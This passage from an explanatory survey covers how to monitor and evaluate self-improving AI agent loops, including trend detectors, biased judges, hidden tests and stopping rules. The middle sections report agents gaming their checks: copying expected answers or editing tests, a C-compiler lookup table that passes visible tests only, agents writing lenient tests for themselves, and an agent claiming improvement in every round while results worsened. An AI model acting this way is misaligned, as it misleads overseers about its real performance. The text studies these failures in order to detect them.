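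Some score series rise even when the agent isn't improving. For example, a stored best score would climb from about 0.60 to about 0.76 over the earlier run of 30 equally good versions. A trend monitor therefore needs fresh scores for the incumbent, from tasks that weren't used to select it.

CUSUM also needs a correct target. One batch of 50 tasks estimates a success rate of 0.70 with a standard error of 6.5 points. If a team sets the target at 0.70 when the true rate has always been 0.66, the average time to a false alarm falls from 180 batches to about 15. Wheeler (2022) objects more generally that CUSUM assumes the process already runs predictably, which a monitor might be expected to establish.

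Choosing a target is harder when the agent is supposed to improve. If the agent climbs from 0.70 to 0.80 and then falls back to 0.72, a detector that checks only for drops below a fixed target of 0.70 will probably miss the fall. A two-sided detector would have raised an alarm during the climb. A target that follows recent scores avoids both problems, but it can also follow a decline. Suppose the target is the average of the previous ten batches and the true score falls by half a point per batch. Even after the agent has lost 20 points, the target is only 2.75 points above the current score, which is less than the 4-point allowance. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found both failures in simulated groups of agents and conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

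Checking trends repeatedly raises the error rate, as it does with acceptance tests. If a team flags every round that scores two standard errors below target, an agent that hasn't changed will trigger at least one flag in 37% of 20-round runs. Refitting a slope after each round and stopping at the first significant result has the same effect. CUSUM is designed for repeated checks, but it only limits how often false alarms happen, so an unchanged agent will eventually trigger one.

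Setting a classical threshold also requires knowing how scores vary before the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that this is impractical for text from a language model and builds detectors from e-processes instead.

Thresholds that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned detectors on GPT-4o-mini conversations and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 conversations with a planted drift for one model and 1 of 18 for the other. A simple threshold on a different signal caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In ordinary conversations the decline began with the first turn, so any early turns a monitor used as its baseline already included some of it.

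### Testing whether regret is shrinking

A score trend shows whether the agent is getting better, but not whether it is getting closer to the best available alternative. That requires a trend in regret, the performance lost relative to a comparator. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests for checking from a finite run whether regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because they knew of no existing principled way to do so.

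The first counts how often average regret, R_t / t, falls from one round to the next. If falls are no more likely than rises, the probability of at least s falls in T − 1 steps is at most

(1/2ᵀ⁻¹) × Σ C(T−1, j), summed from j = s to T − 1,

where C(T−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the steps. With 20 rounds and 14 falls out of 19, this gives a p-value of 0.03.

The second test fits a straight line to the logarithm of cumulative regret:

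log R_t = β₀ log t + β₁.

An estimate of β₀ below 1 suggests sublinear growth. If β₀ is 0.5, for instance, regret only doubles when the number of rounds quadruples.

Park and colleagues tried these tests on models that repeatedly chose between two options and then saw the loss for each. In 500-round runs, GPT-4o's estimated β₀ ranged from 0.28 to 0.86, depending on how the losses changed. The two tests sometimes disagreed. When losses followed a steady trend, the p-value was 0.02 for the count but 0.5 for the regression. When losses rose and fell in a wave, the p-value was 0.09 for the count but rounded to zero for the regression.

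GPT-4 also had clear failures. In one, the researchers set the losses after the model chose, giving the option it favoured a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. Neither test could rule out that regret was growing in proportion to time. These models are now old, so the tests will probably stay useful for longer than the scores.

Falling average regret shows that the loop has lost less in recent rounds than it did on average in earlier ones, but not that average regret is heading for zero. Suppose a loop loses 0.40 in its first round and 0.30 in every round after that. Its average regret after t rounds is 0.30 + 0.10/t, which falls at every step. After 20 rounds, the count gives a p-value of about 2 in a million, and the regression estimates β₀ at 0.93. Both tests suggest sublinear regret, even though the loop will keep losing 0.30 per round.

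Average regret can also keep falling while the agent gets worse. If the average is 0.30 and the next three rounds have regrets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the average falls each time even though the rounds are getting worse. Both tests also need the regret series, which Park and colleagues could calculate only because they generated the loss for every option.

### Re-running a fixed old version

A score can change because the agent, the tasks or the evaluator changed. In one experiment by Helm and colleagues, agents that never updated their stored answers stayed nearly perfect on questions with fixed answers, but fell to about 20%, roughly what guessing would achieve, on questions whose answers kept changing. Their scores fell because the correct answers had changed, not because their memories had got worse.

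A team can separate these causes by keeping one old version unchanged and re-running it at intervals, on the same tasks and with the same evaluator as the current version. If new tasks or a new judge model shift every version's score by cₜ, then

- current version's score = Jₜ + cₜ + noise
- old version's score = J₀ + cₜ + noise
- difference = Jₜ − J₀ + noise.

The shift cancels out. In this example, the second check could come out in either of two ways:

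| Check | Current version | Fixed old version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Round 20, after the tasks get harder | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Round 20, after the judge gets more lenient | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The current version's score moves in the opposite direction to its lead in both cases, falling by 6 points with harder tasks and rising by 6 points with a lenient judge.

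These figures leave out noise, which is considerable. With 40 shared tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 0.077, and the change between two independent leads has a standard error of about 0.11. Changes of 2 points are far too small to detect this way, since each check would need about 4,800 tasks for such a change to equal two standard errors. Detecting a steady trend across many checks would take fewer tasks per check.

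The old version has to preserve everything that affects its behaviour, including the underlying model. If a provider updates the model behind the same name, running an old AGENTS.md file no longer reproduces the old agent. Saved outputs help reveal problems with the judge, because if today's judge marks last month's saved answers differently, it must have changed or be inconsistent.

The shift cancels only if it affects both versions equally, so a new judge that favours the current version's style will widen the lead without improvement in the agent. Very easy tasks can shrink the lead by pushing both versions' scores towards 100%.

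### When a new version changes its own environment

Re-running an old version assumes that both versions face the same conditions, but deploying an agent can change those conditions. Suppose the coding agent's old file fixes 60% of bug reports and a new file would fix 66% of the same reports. Once the team deploys the new file, users start to write vaguer reports, of which the new file fixes 57% and the old one would fix 52%. The new file does better than the old one on both sets of reports, yet the success rate has fallen from 60% to 57% since the switch.

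Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study this difference. They write M[π] for the world that results from deploying version π, and define the real improvement from a new version π′ as

Δ* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

Each version's real score is measured in the world as that version has changed it. An evaluator that ignores these changes gives a different estimate of the gain, Δ_V. If its score for every version is within ε of the real score, any real gain larger than 2ε will still appear as a gain. For example, if the evaluator's scores are off by at most 2 points, any real gain above 4 points will appear as a gain.

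Average accuracy isn't enough, though. Suppose an evaluator ranks a thousand versions correctly except for one neighbouring pair, whose scores it swaps. Its overall accuracy is almost perfect, but it will be wrong every time the loop proposes replacing the better version in that pair with the worse one.

The experiments used two simplified poker games and a multi-agent environment called Melting Pot. In 51 of 90 decisions, none of the candidates the evaluator ranked best was also best after deployment. In one of the poker games, 2.5% of the updates that looked beneficial turned out to be harmful when opponents could adapt for one step, compared with 51.7% when they could adapt for eight. An update can therefore look good in a short trial because the environment hasn't had time to respond.

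Realistic trials take more resources than ordinary evaluations, so Wang and colleagues propose running them only on the candidates where the result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic trials, the average shortfall from the best choice was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the candidates to test were chosen at random. There was no clear difference in two earlier driving experiments with two trials, or in the main Melting Pot comparison. All of these were simulations, so they show that such reversals can happen but don't show how often they affect deployed coding agents.

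A real team can keep the old version on a few repositories and use the new one on others, with separate groups of users. Each version then receives the reports that its own behaviour encourages. The comparison is noisier because the two versions no longer share tasks.

### A component failure behind a healthy total

Even a correct alarm on a total score gives little information about what went wrong. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in an early version of a system that trained a small language model to write tools. Each tool had a Python function and a description of how to call it. A structural check confirmed that the description matched the code. A second model, the evaluator, then tried to answer test questions with the tool. The combined reward covered both stages.

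| Training step | Combined reward | Test-question score | Tools failing the structural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.363 | 0.386 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 1.809 | 0.466 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 23.9% |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 28.6% |

The combined reward rose for five steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write tools whose descriptions named functions that weren't in the code. Tam and colleagues recommend tracking the failure rate separately, with an alarm above 10%.

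That alarm would have caught the failure at step 6, but the combined reward fell at step 6 too. The failure rate was only 2.6% at step 5, too low to give an earlier warning. The alarm would also have gone off during the first two steps, while the model was still learning. In this case, the separate series is more useful for finding the cause of the failure than for detecting it sooner.

The cause was hard to find because the evaluator had also changed. After step 5, the system replaced it with a newer copy of the model in training, so scores could have dropped because the new evaluator was worse. To test this, Tam and colleagues looked only at tools that had passed the structural check. These answered an average of 5.44 out of 8 test questions at step 5 and 5.26 at step 6.

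A tool that failed the check scored zero, so the step-6 score is (5.26 / 8) × (1 − 0.239) = 0.50. Had the failure rate stayed at 2.6%, the score would have been 0.64. About 14 of the 16 points lost therefore came from structural failures, and at most 2 from the new evaluator or poorer tools. Scoring the same saved tools with both evaluators would have separated the last two causes.

Monitoring several series separately produces more false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on several channels of an agent's behaviour. If ten independent channels each produce a false alarm every 180 batches, the team will get one about every 18 batches, so each channel needs a higher threshold than it would alone.

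## Evaluators that are biased as well as noisy

An evaluator that never changes can still mislead a loop if it scores some versions higher for reasons unrelated to their quality. Acceptance tests and trend monitors don't protect against this, because they use the evaluator's long-run average score as the measure of true quality.

### What an acceptance test certifies

Let b be the evaluator's bias towards a version: the average score it would give that version over unlimited tasks, minus the version's true score J. When a loop compares a candidate with the incumbent,

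measured difference = (J_new − J_old) + (b_new − b_old) + noise.

Adding tasks reduces only the noise, not the bias, as with the evaluator that favoured long comments. Suppose an edit makes the coding agent write longer and more confident descriptions of its fixes. The edit lowers J by 2 points but raises a language-model judge's average score by 5, so the bias changes by 7 points. The table gives the approximate chance that a loop accepts this edit, assuming the paired difference has a standard error of 7.7 points on 40 tasks, as in the earlier example.

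| Tasks | Greedy, unbiased evaluator | Test at 5%, unbiased evaluator | Greedy, biased judge | Test at 5%, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 3% | 74% | 16% |
| 400 | 21% | 0.7% | 98% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With the biased judge, a stricter error rate would only increase the number of tasks at which acceptance becomes almost certain.

Passing the test therefore shows, at the stated error rate, that this evaluator would give the candidate a higher average score than the incumbent on the kind of tasks in the sample. Concluding that J is higher also requires a limit on the change in bias, which more scores from the same evaluator can't supply. If a team knows that no edit can change the bias by more than 3 points, a lower confidence bound above 3 points on the measured gain establishes a true gain.

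A loop selects for bias just as it selects for lucky noise. Suppose the proposed edits have independent, normally distributed effects on J and on the bias, both averaging zero, with standard deviations of 3 points for J and 4 for the bias. Even with unlimited tasks, an edit that raises the evaluator's score by 10 points has an expected true gain of only 10 × 9/(9 + 16) = 3.6 points. If the agent later runs out of easy improvements and the standard deviation of the effects on J drops to 1 point, the expected true gain from the same measured gain falls to 10 × 1/(1 + 16) ≈ 0.6 points.

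### Score inflation in essay editing

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, used one language model as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Each essay went through five rounds in which the judge scored the draft out of 10 and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. Three human graders scored every draft using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

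With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell on the last rewrite. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the human scores for its later drafts rose too.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the draft it was scoring gave scores close to the humans'. Most of the bias therefore came from the earlier rounds in the judge's context, not from how the model scores essays in general. The judge's scores were inflated when it saw the same number of earlier rounds as the author. When the two saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant.

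The bias b can grow during a run even if the model and the rubric never change. Starting a fresh judge for every comparison is an easy way to avoid this particular problem. Both models are several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

### A loop that claimed progress every time

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to attract more sign-ups. The evidence of success was a simulator's count of sign-ups from a fixed group of invented users, not anything the agent wrote. The users' chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear sign-up button or link, how much data it had to load, how many sign-up steps there were and how long the text was.

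The simulator reused the same random numbers every round, so the count changed only when the page did. It ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach, so the agent's description of an edit didn't affect the count.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit. The first relied on the agent's claim that the edit was an improvement. The second used a stronger language model as judge, which read the full pages, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. It was instructed to reject edits by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third kept an edit only if the simulator's count rose.

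Each arrangement had three runs of six rounds, for 54 rounds in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them. Park and Choi call this a "progress mirage". The starting page averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

| Basis for the decision | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that didn't raise sign-ups | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
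| Agent's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The 0% in the last row follows from the rule, because that loop made its decisions using the same count that Park and Choi used to grade it.

In one run that relied on the agent's claims, all six edits sounded like sensible marketing advice. The first three removed steps and added a clear invitation to sign up, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104. The next three added user testimonials and an email box to the landing page, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and then 91.

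Based on its reported error rates, the stronger judge accepted four of the ten edits that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected rewrites that increased them by 15 and 16. Accepting nine of the 18 edits at random would do at least this well about a third of the time. The judge could work out the page's size from its text, but it had no way to determine how much size mattered to these users.

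In a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unproductive edits. When edits were accepted on the agent's own claim instead, half were unproductive. This suggests that the judge failed on the first task mainly because it lacked information rather than ability.

The study is a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and a synthetic outcome measure. They chose how strongly each page feature affected sign-ups, and other choices would have produced a different percentage. They defend their choices by citing research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. They also changed their definition of a mirage. Their draft plan had counted an accepted edit as a mirage only if it had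 exactly zero effect, which gave a rate of 0% for all three arrangements, because every unproductive edit that the first two accepted had made things worse. The new definition makes more sense, but the change is another reason to treat the result as exploratory.

### When the evidence is in the code

Language models can be good judges of whether a coding agent has cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where they could easily cheat by copying the expected answers into their programs or editing the tests. A judge model then read the problem and the finished program.

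On the problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. Hidden tests added little, and in three cases Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed them without solving the general problem.

These results don't contradict the sign-up study, because a judge can see a copied list of answers in a program but can't tell from a web page how users will react to it. The sample of clear cases is small, since Codex and Claude Code, the two agents whose work the judges assessed, copied answers on only four of the unambiguous problems. The human reviewers mainly checked solutions that some method had flagged, so they could have missed cheating that no method detected. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger codebases, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that their problems involve only a single step.

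*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the project. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length is only a rough guide (R² = 0.21).

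The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. During one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version simply looked up each visible test program in a table of stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. If the hidden score stands in for J, then

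measured difference = −43 (true change) + 87 (change in bias) = +44 points.

The search chose the lookup table. A paired acceptance test would have accepted it too, with a p-value below 0.0001, because the table failed only one or two of the 46 visible tests.

Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts couldn't share information. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore partly measures how hard it is to build large programs. With or without cheating, the visible score overstates what the agent has built.

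Longer searches can make the problem worse. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, while the hidden score measured how fast a full model trained with it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. When agents were asked to review their own work for signs of cheating after every large jump in the visible score, the share of runs that improved only that score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on this benchmark, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

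### Agents that write their own tests

If the agent also writes the tests, it can change the evaluator's bias directly, even without intending to cheat. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to play Atari games, write tests for those programs, and revise both for ten rounds. They then measured the programs' game scores under conditions the agents hadn't seen, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

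They tried seven models on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them scored below random play. In one run of the game Breakout, the hidden score went from 17.6 to 7.5, then to 18.1, then to 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of the agent's tests throughout. Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests didn't reliably help, because an agent can add stricter tests for situations that rarely come up in real play.

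Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, runs the candidate and the incumbent on a hidden set of games, rejects the candidate if it is clearly worse, and tells the agent only whether it accepted the edit. With equal numbers of proposals on Breakout, the average final score across four models was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A rule that used the agent's own tests but restored the incumbent after a rejection reached 13.9, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from being able to keep the incumbent rather than from the hidden games. SEAL's lead over that rule was larger in the main Breakout experiment, which didn't equalise the number of proposals. With Gemini-3-Flash, for example, SEAL scored 30.0 and the rule scored 13.4.

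Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on rules that use only evidence the agent can see:

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − d.

Here d is the total variation distance between the evidence produced by harmful candidates and by other candidates. If both kinds of candidate produce the same evidence, d is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, no better than flipping a coin. In the sign-up study, the judge's error rates of 37.5% and 40% add up to 77.5%.

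### Why asking the judge again isn't enough

Suppose a judge picks the better of two versions 70% of the time, and its errors are independent across calls. A majority vote over nine calls will be right about 90% of the time. But if the judge is biased toward the worse version's style and picks that version 70% of the time, the majority vote will be wrong about 90% of the time.

Averaging scores has the same limitation. If one call has error variance σ² and the errors of any two calls have correlation ρ, the average of k calls has variance

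σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the errors of different calls have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten calls reduces the standard error by 26%, and averaging more calls can't reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging doesn't reduce any bias that all the calls share.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a condition under which repeating a check helps. Suppose a checker accepts each answer with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. A majority vote over N independent checks then disagrees with the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is about 5% for 55 checks. But a wrong answer that passes a single check two times in three will pass a majority vote almost every time. Lu adds that correlated calls to a judge aren't independent checks, and that repeated agreement doesn't show that the judge is right.

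A different model may help if it makes different mistakes, but finding that out requires something more reliable to compare both models with.

Repeated attempts by the agent can make matters worse, because each wrong answer is another one the judge might accept by mistake. The same is true of each worthless candidate in a long run.

### Finding answers more often and solving more tasks

Even with a perfect checker, a score can rise either because the agent has become better at finding answers that were already within its reach or because it can now solve tasks that it previously couldn't solve at all. Lu separates the two in an experiment on repairing small logic programs. Each program combines eight inputs with seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. The checker tries every possible input, so it never accepts a wrong program.

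One search method tries the possible programs in a fixed order. Another uses the same order, but whenever a program fails, it records the input that exposed the mistake and skips other programs that would fail on it. Both methods can eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks, but the second needed an average of 10.4 checks instead of 1,094. It never needed more than 35, so on a benchmark that allowed 35 checks per task, it would solve every task, while the first method would solve 1.6% of them.

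By contrast, letting the search edit all seven operators, instead of only the four closest to the inputs, raised the number of tasks it could solve from 81 to 2,187. Lu proves that at least one of the new tasks has no solution under the old permissions. The larger set of possible programs also slowed the simple search, which averaged 1,094 checks per task, up from 41. An agent that can solve more tasks may therefore score lower when the number of attempts is limited.

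Lu used explicit search procedures and no language model, so the numbers don't predict how real agents will behave. But a team can apply the same distinction by giving the old version of its coding agent many more attempts. If the old version then solves the same tasks as the new one, the edit mainly made solutions easier to find. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the old version might have solved them with even more attempts.

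### Outcome measurements, hidden tests and human audits

If the agent can't alter an outcome measurement, it can't improve its score by describing its work more favourably. The measurement can also give the agent very little information. When Park and Choi's simulator reported only whether it had accepted each edit, the loop averaged 110.0 final sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the simulator also reported the counts.

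The measured outcome still has to be the right one. The simulator counted the removal of email verification as an improvement because sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the same edit because it would add unverified accounts, and many website owners would reject it for the same reason. Real outcomes are also noisy and slow to arrive. If 3% of visitors sign up, an increase to 3.3% equals two standard errors only after about 26,000 visitors per version.

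Hidden tests are quicker, but they need to check different things from the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but only 83.3% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The standard suite tests only whether valid programs run correctly, so adding more tests of that kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

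Adding more kinds of visible tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database project fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests can also rank two versions wrongly. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the score on its hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score in the separate final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Keeping the hidden scores secret seems to help. SEAL did at least as well with secret scores as with disclosed ones for all six models, but there were only three runs per model.

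Another kind of hidden check looks for cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in an agent's environment, so software can detect with certainty whether the agent has used one. This shows how readily an agent cheats, but it can't detect loopholes that nobody planted.

Human audits can estimate the change in bias itself. People compare the two versions on a random sample of the tasks that the judge has scored, without knowing which version is which. Then

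corrected difference = judge's difference on all tasks − (judge's difference − humans' difference) on the audited tasks.

Suppose the judge's score rises by 5 points on 4,000 tasks. On 100 audited tasks, the judge's score rises by 6 points and the human score falls by 1, so the estimated change in bias is 7 points. The corrected change in score is 5 − 7 = −2 points. This assumes the human ratings are unbiased, but people can also prefer a confident style.

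The correction is also noisy. If the gap between the judge's and the humans' score differences has a standard deviation of 0.4 per task, auditing 100 tasks gives the correction a standard error of 4 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 1,600 tasks. Auditing every edit would therefore be expensive and would still miss small losses.

Larger losses are easier to detect, so it can make sense to audit less often and compare the current version with the last one that passed an audit. If ten accepted edits each lower J by 2 points, the total loss is 20 points. With 100 audited tasks, that is five standard errors, while the loss from each edit is half a standard error. But users have to work with a deteriorating agent until the next audit.

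## Deciding when to stop

A loop can judge every edit correctly and still stop at the wrong time. Stopping too early misses gains, while stopping too late wastes money and allows more errors from noise and evaluator bias. Developers mostly stop a loop when it reaches a target score, when several rounds pass without improvement, when a judge declares the task complete, or when another round would cost more than it is likely to gain. They usually also set a fixed budget as a backstop.

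*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these stopping rules. Its loop edits a workflow, a program that calls language models and tools. In each round, a strong language model reads the code, some failed tasks and the history of earlier edits, then proposes a rewrite. The loop keeps the rewrite if it beats the best training accuracy so far, or if it ties and scores higher on a separate evaluation set. The loop stops after five consecutive rounds without improvement, when the budget runs out, or when it reaches a target accuracy, though this target is usually left unset.

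### A target score

Suppose a team tells its loop to stop when the coding agent passes at least 70% of 40 tasks. A version with a true score of 60% passes at least 28 of them with probability about 0.13. Over 20 independent measurements, the chance that at least one reaches the target is 1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94. This is true whether the loop measures one version 20 times or tests 20 equally good versions once each. On average, the loop stops at about the eighth measurement and reports a success that is due to chance.

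The rule can also fail to stop when it should, because a version with a true score of exactly 0.70 misses the target 42% of the time. Requiring a second pass on 40 fresh tasks lowers the chance of a false stop over 20 rounds from 94% to 28%, but the 0.70 version then passes both tests only a third of the time. Using 160 tasks per measurement works better, lowering the chance of a false stop to 11%.

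*OpenSkill* (2026) stops the loop when a version gets a perfect score from a surrogate evaluator and passes some structural checks. A version with a true score of 0.60 has an 8% chance of a perfect score on five tasks, but almost no chance on 40. Because a loop may never reach a perfect score, *OpenSkill* also limits retries and idle rounds, and stops at 90% of the token budget.

### Counting rounds without improvement

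Suppose one proposal in ten is a real gain and the acceptance test accepts half of the real gains. If we ignore false acceptances, the loop accepts an edit in 5% of rounds. The chance of no acceptance in five rounds is then 0.95⁵ = 77%, even though gains are still available. A loop that stops after five rounds in a row without an acceptance would run for only about six rounds on average. The limit would have to be 59 rounds to bring the 77% below 5%.

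The right count depends on the acceptance rule. The table uses the earlier error rates for comparisons with 10 disagreements and assumes that one proposal in ten raises the true score by 10 points and the others have no effect.

| Acceptance rule | Rounds with an acceptance | Chance that five rounds pass without one | Average length of a run that stops after five | Count needed to make that chance about 5% |
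|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42% | 6% | 35 rounds | 6 |
| Exact paired test at 5% | 2.5% | 88% | 5.4 rounds | 120 |
| Betting test, threshold 20 | 0.9% | 95% | 5.1 rounds | 320 |

A stricter rule rejects more of both real gains and worthless edits, so the count of consecutive rejections reaches its limit sooner. A team that replaces greedy acceptance with a strict test but still stops after five rounds without an acceptance will end most runs almost immediately. Under greedy acceptance, runs last too long because every false acceptance resets the count. Even with no gains left, the loop would run for about 26 rounds on average. The team therefore has to set the acceptance rule and the stopping limit together.

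Kumar and colleagues compare candidates with the best stored score. This can also end a run early, because one lucky score makes later candidates less likely to be accepted.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether five is a good count, because each run was limited to six iterations. The evaluation score improved in 16 of the 30 runs, and 12 of those reached their best score in iteration 4 or 5. This suggests that the limit ended some runs while they were still improving.

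### A judge's declaration

Instead of counting, a loop can use a language model to judge whether the work is finished. One problem is that models' judgements of individual edits are biased. Models also differ greatly in how readily they stop.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, test each draft in conversations and declare when they were done. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves done in all 18 of their runs, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still hadn't stopped. It claimed a significant improvement for version 50, but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels.

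The instructions also affected how often runs ended with a declaration. Across all six models, 15 of 18 runs did so when the model had no assigned goal, compared with 7 of 18 when its task was to improve itself. The experiment had no outside score, so it can't show which models stopped at the right time. But a declaration that depends so heavily on the model and the wording is weak evidence that the task is complete.

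*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared stopping rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA. A model wrote each answer, then revised it in response to a critic. A rule that waited for the critic's approval never stopped before the six-round limit. Stopping when two revisions in a row barely changed the answer's meaning saved 38% of the tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. A version that also had a judge score every round used 129% more tokens than running all six rounds.

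A judge may be more useful for comparing finished rounds than for declaring the work complete. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), language models and human experts scored successive rounds of advice on growing rice. The best model judge's highest-scoring round was within one round of the experts' highest-scoring round in 87.5% of the score series. For the worst judge, which was the model that had written the advice, the figure was 12.5%. This was a single case study, and a judge can identify a peak this way only after the loop has passed it.

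### Comparing the next gain with its cost

None of these rules accounts for what another round is worth. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman studied a version of this problem where someone pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best one. As *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) explains, each box has a reservation price, which is how much the best prize in hand would have to be worth for opening that box to be just worth its cost. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

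*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this to repeated answers from one language model, where every box has the same price v. If X is the score of the next attempt and c the cost of making it, v satisfies

E[max(X − v, 0)] = c.

Suppose each new attempt at an instruction file has a true score equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.80. The left side is then (0.80 − v)² / 0.60. If a percentage point of accuracy is worth $400 to the team and a round costs $60, the cost equals 0.15 points, so c = 0.0015 and v = 0.77. At that score, one attempt in ten would be better, by an average of 1.5 points, so the expected gain from another round is 0.15 points, the same as its cost. If a round cost $240, the team should stop at 0.74.

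This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and scores are accurate. In most agent loops, edits build on each other, so a better comparison is between the cost of a round and

chance of a real gain × chance that the test catches it × size of the gain × value per point.

Suppose one proposal in ten adds 5 points, the test accepts half of those, and each point is worth $400. A round that tests one proposal is then worth an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × $400 = $100, before subtracting any harm from false acceptances. If each round costs $60, the loop should continue as long as at least 6% of proposals are real gains.

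The team can read the cost of a round from its bills, but it has to guess the other inputs. The value of a point depends on how long people will use the agent and how much its failures harm them. The chance that the test detects a gain depends on the gain's size. The share of good proposals is especially hard to estimate because it usually falls as the loop uses up the easy improvements.

Rounds without an acceptance give some information about the share of proposals that still help. Suppose the team starts out 80% sure that one proposal in ten still helps, and otherwise thinks that none do. Each round without an acceptance multiplies the odds that some still help by 0.95, and after 20 of them the next round is no longer worth $60. If the team starts out 90% sure, it should stop after 35 such rounds, and if it starts out only about 65% sure, after five. These counts are somewhat too low because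 they include only the expected gain from the next round, and a success would also show that more gains are likely.

*BEACON* (2025) automates this kind of updating for repeated answers to one prompt. It revises its estimate of the score distribution after each answer and continues sampling while the expected gain from another answer justifies the extra compute. It samples for longer when the estimate is more uncertain.

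### Evidence that improvement has run out

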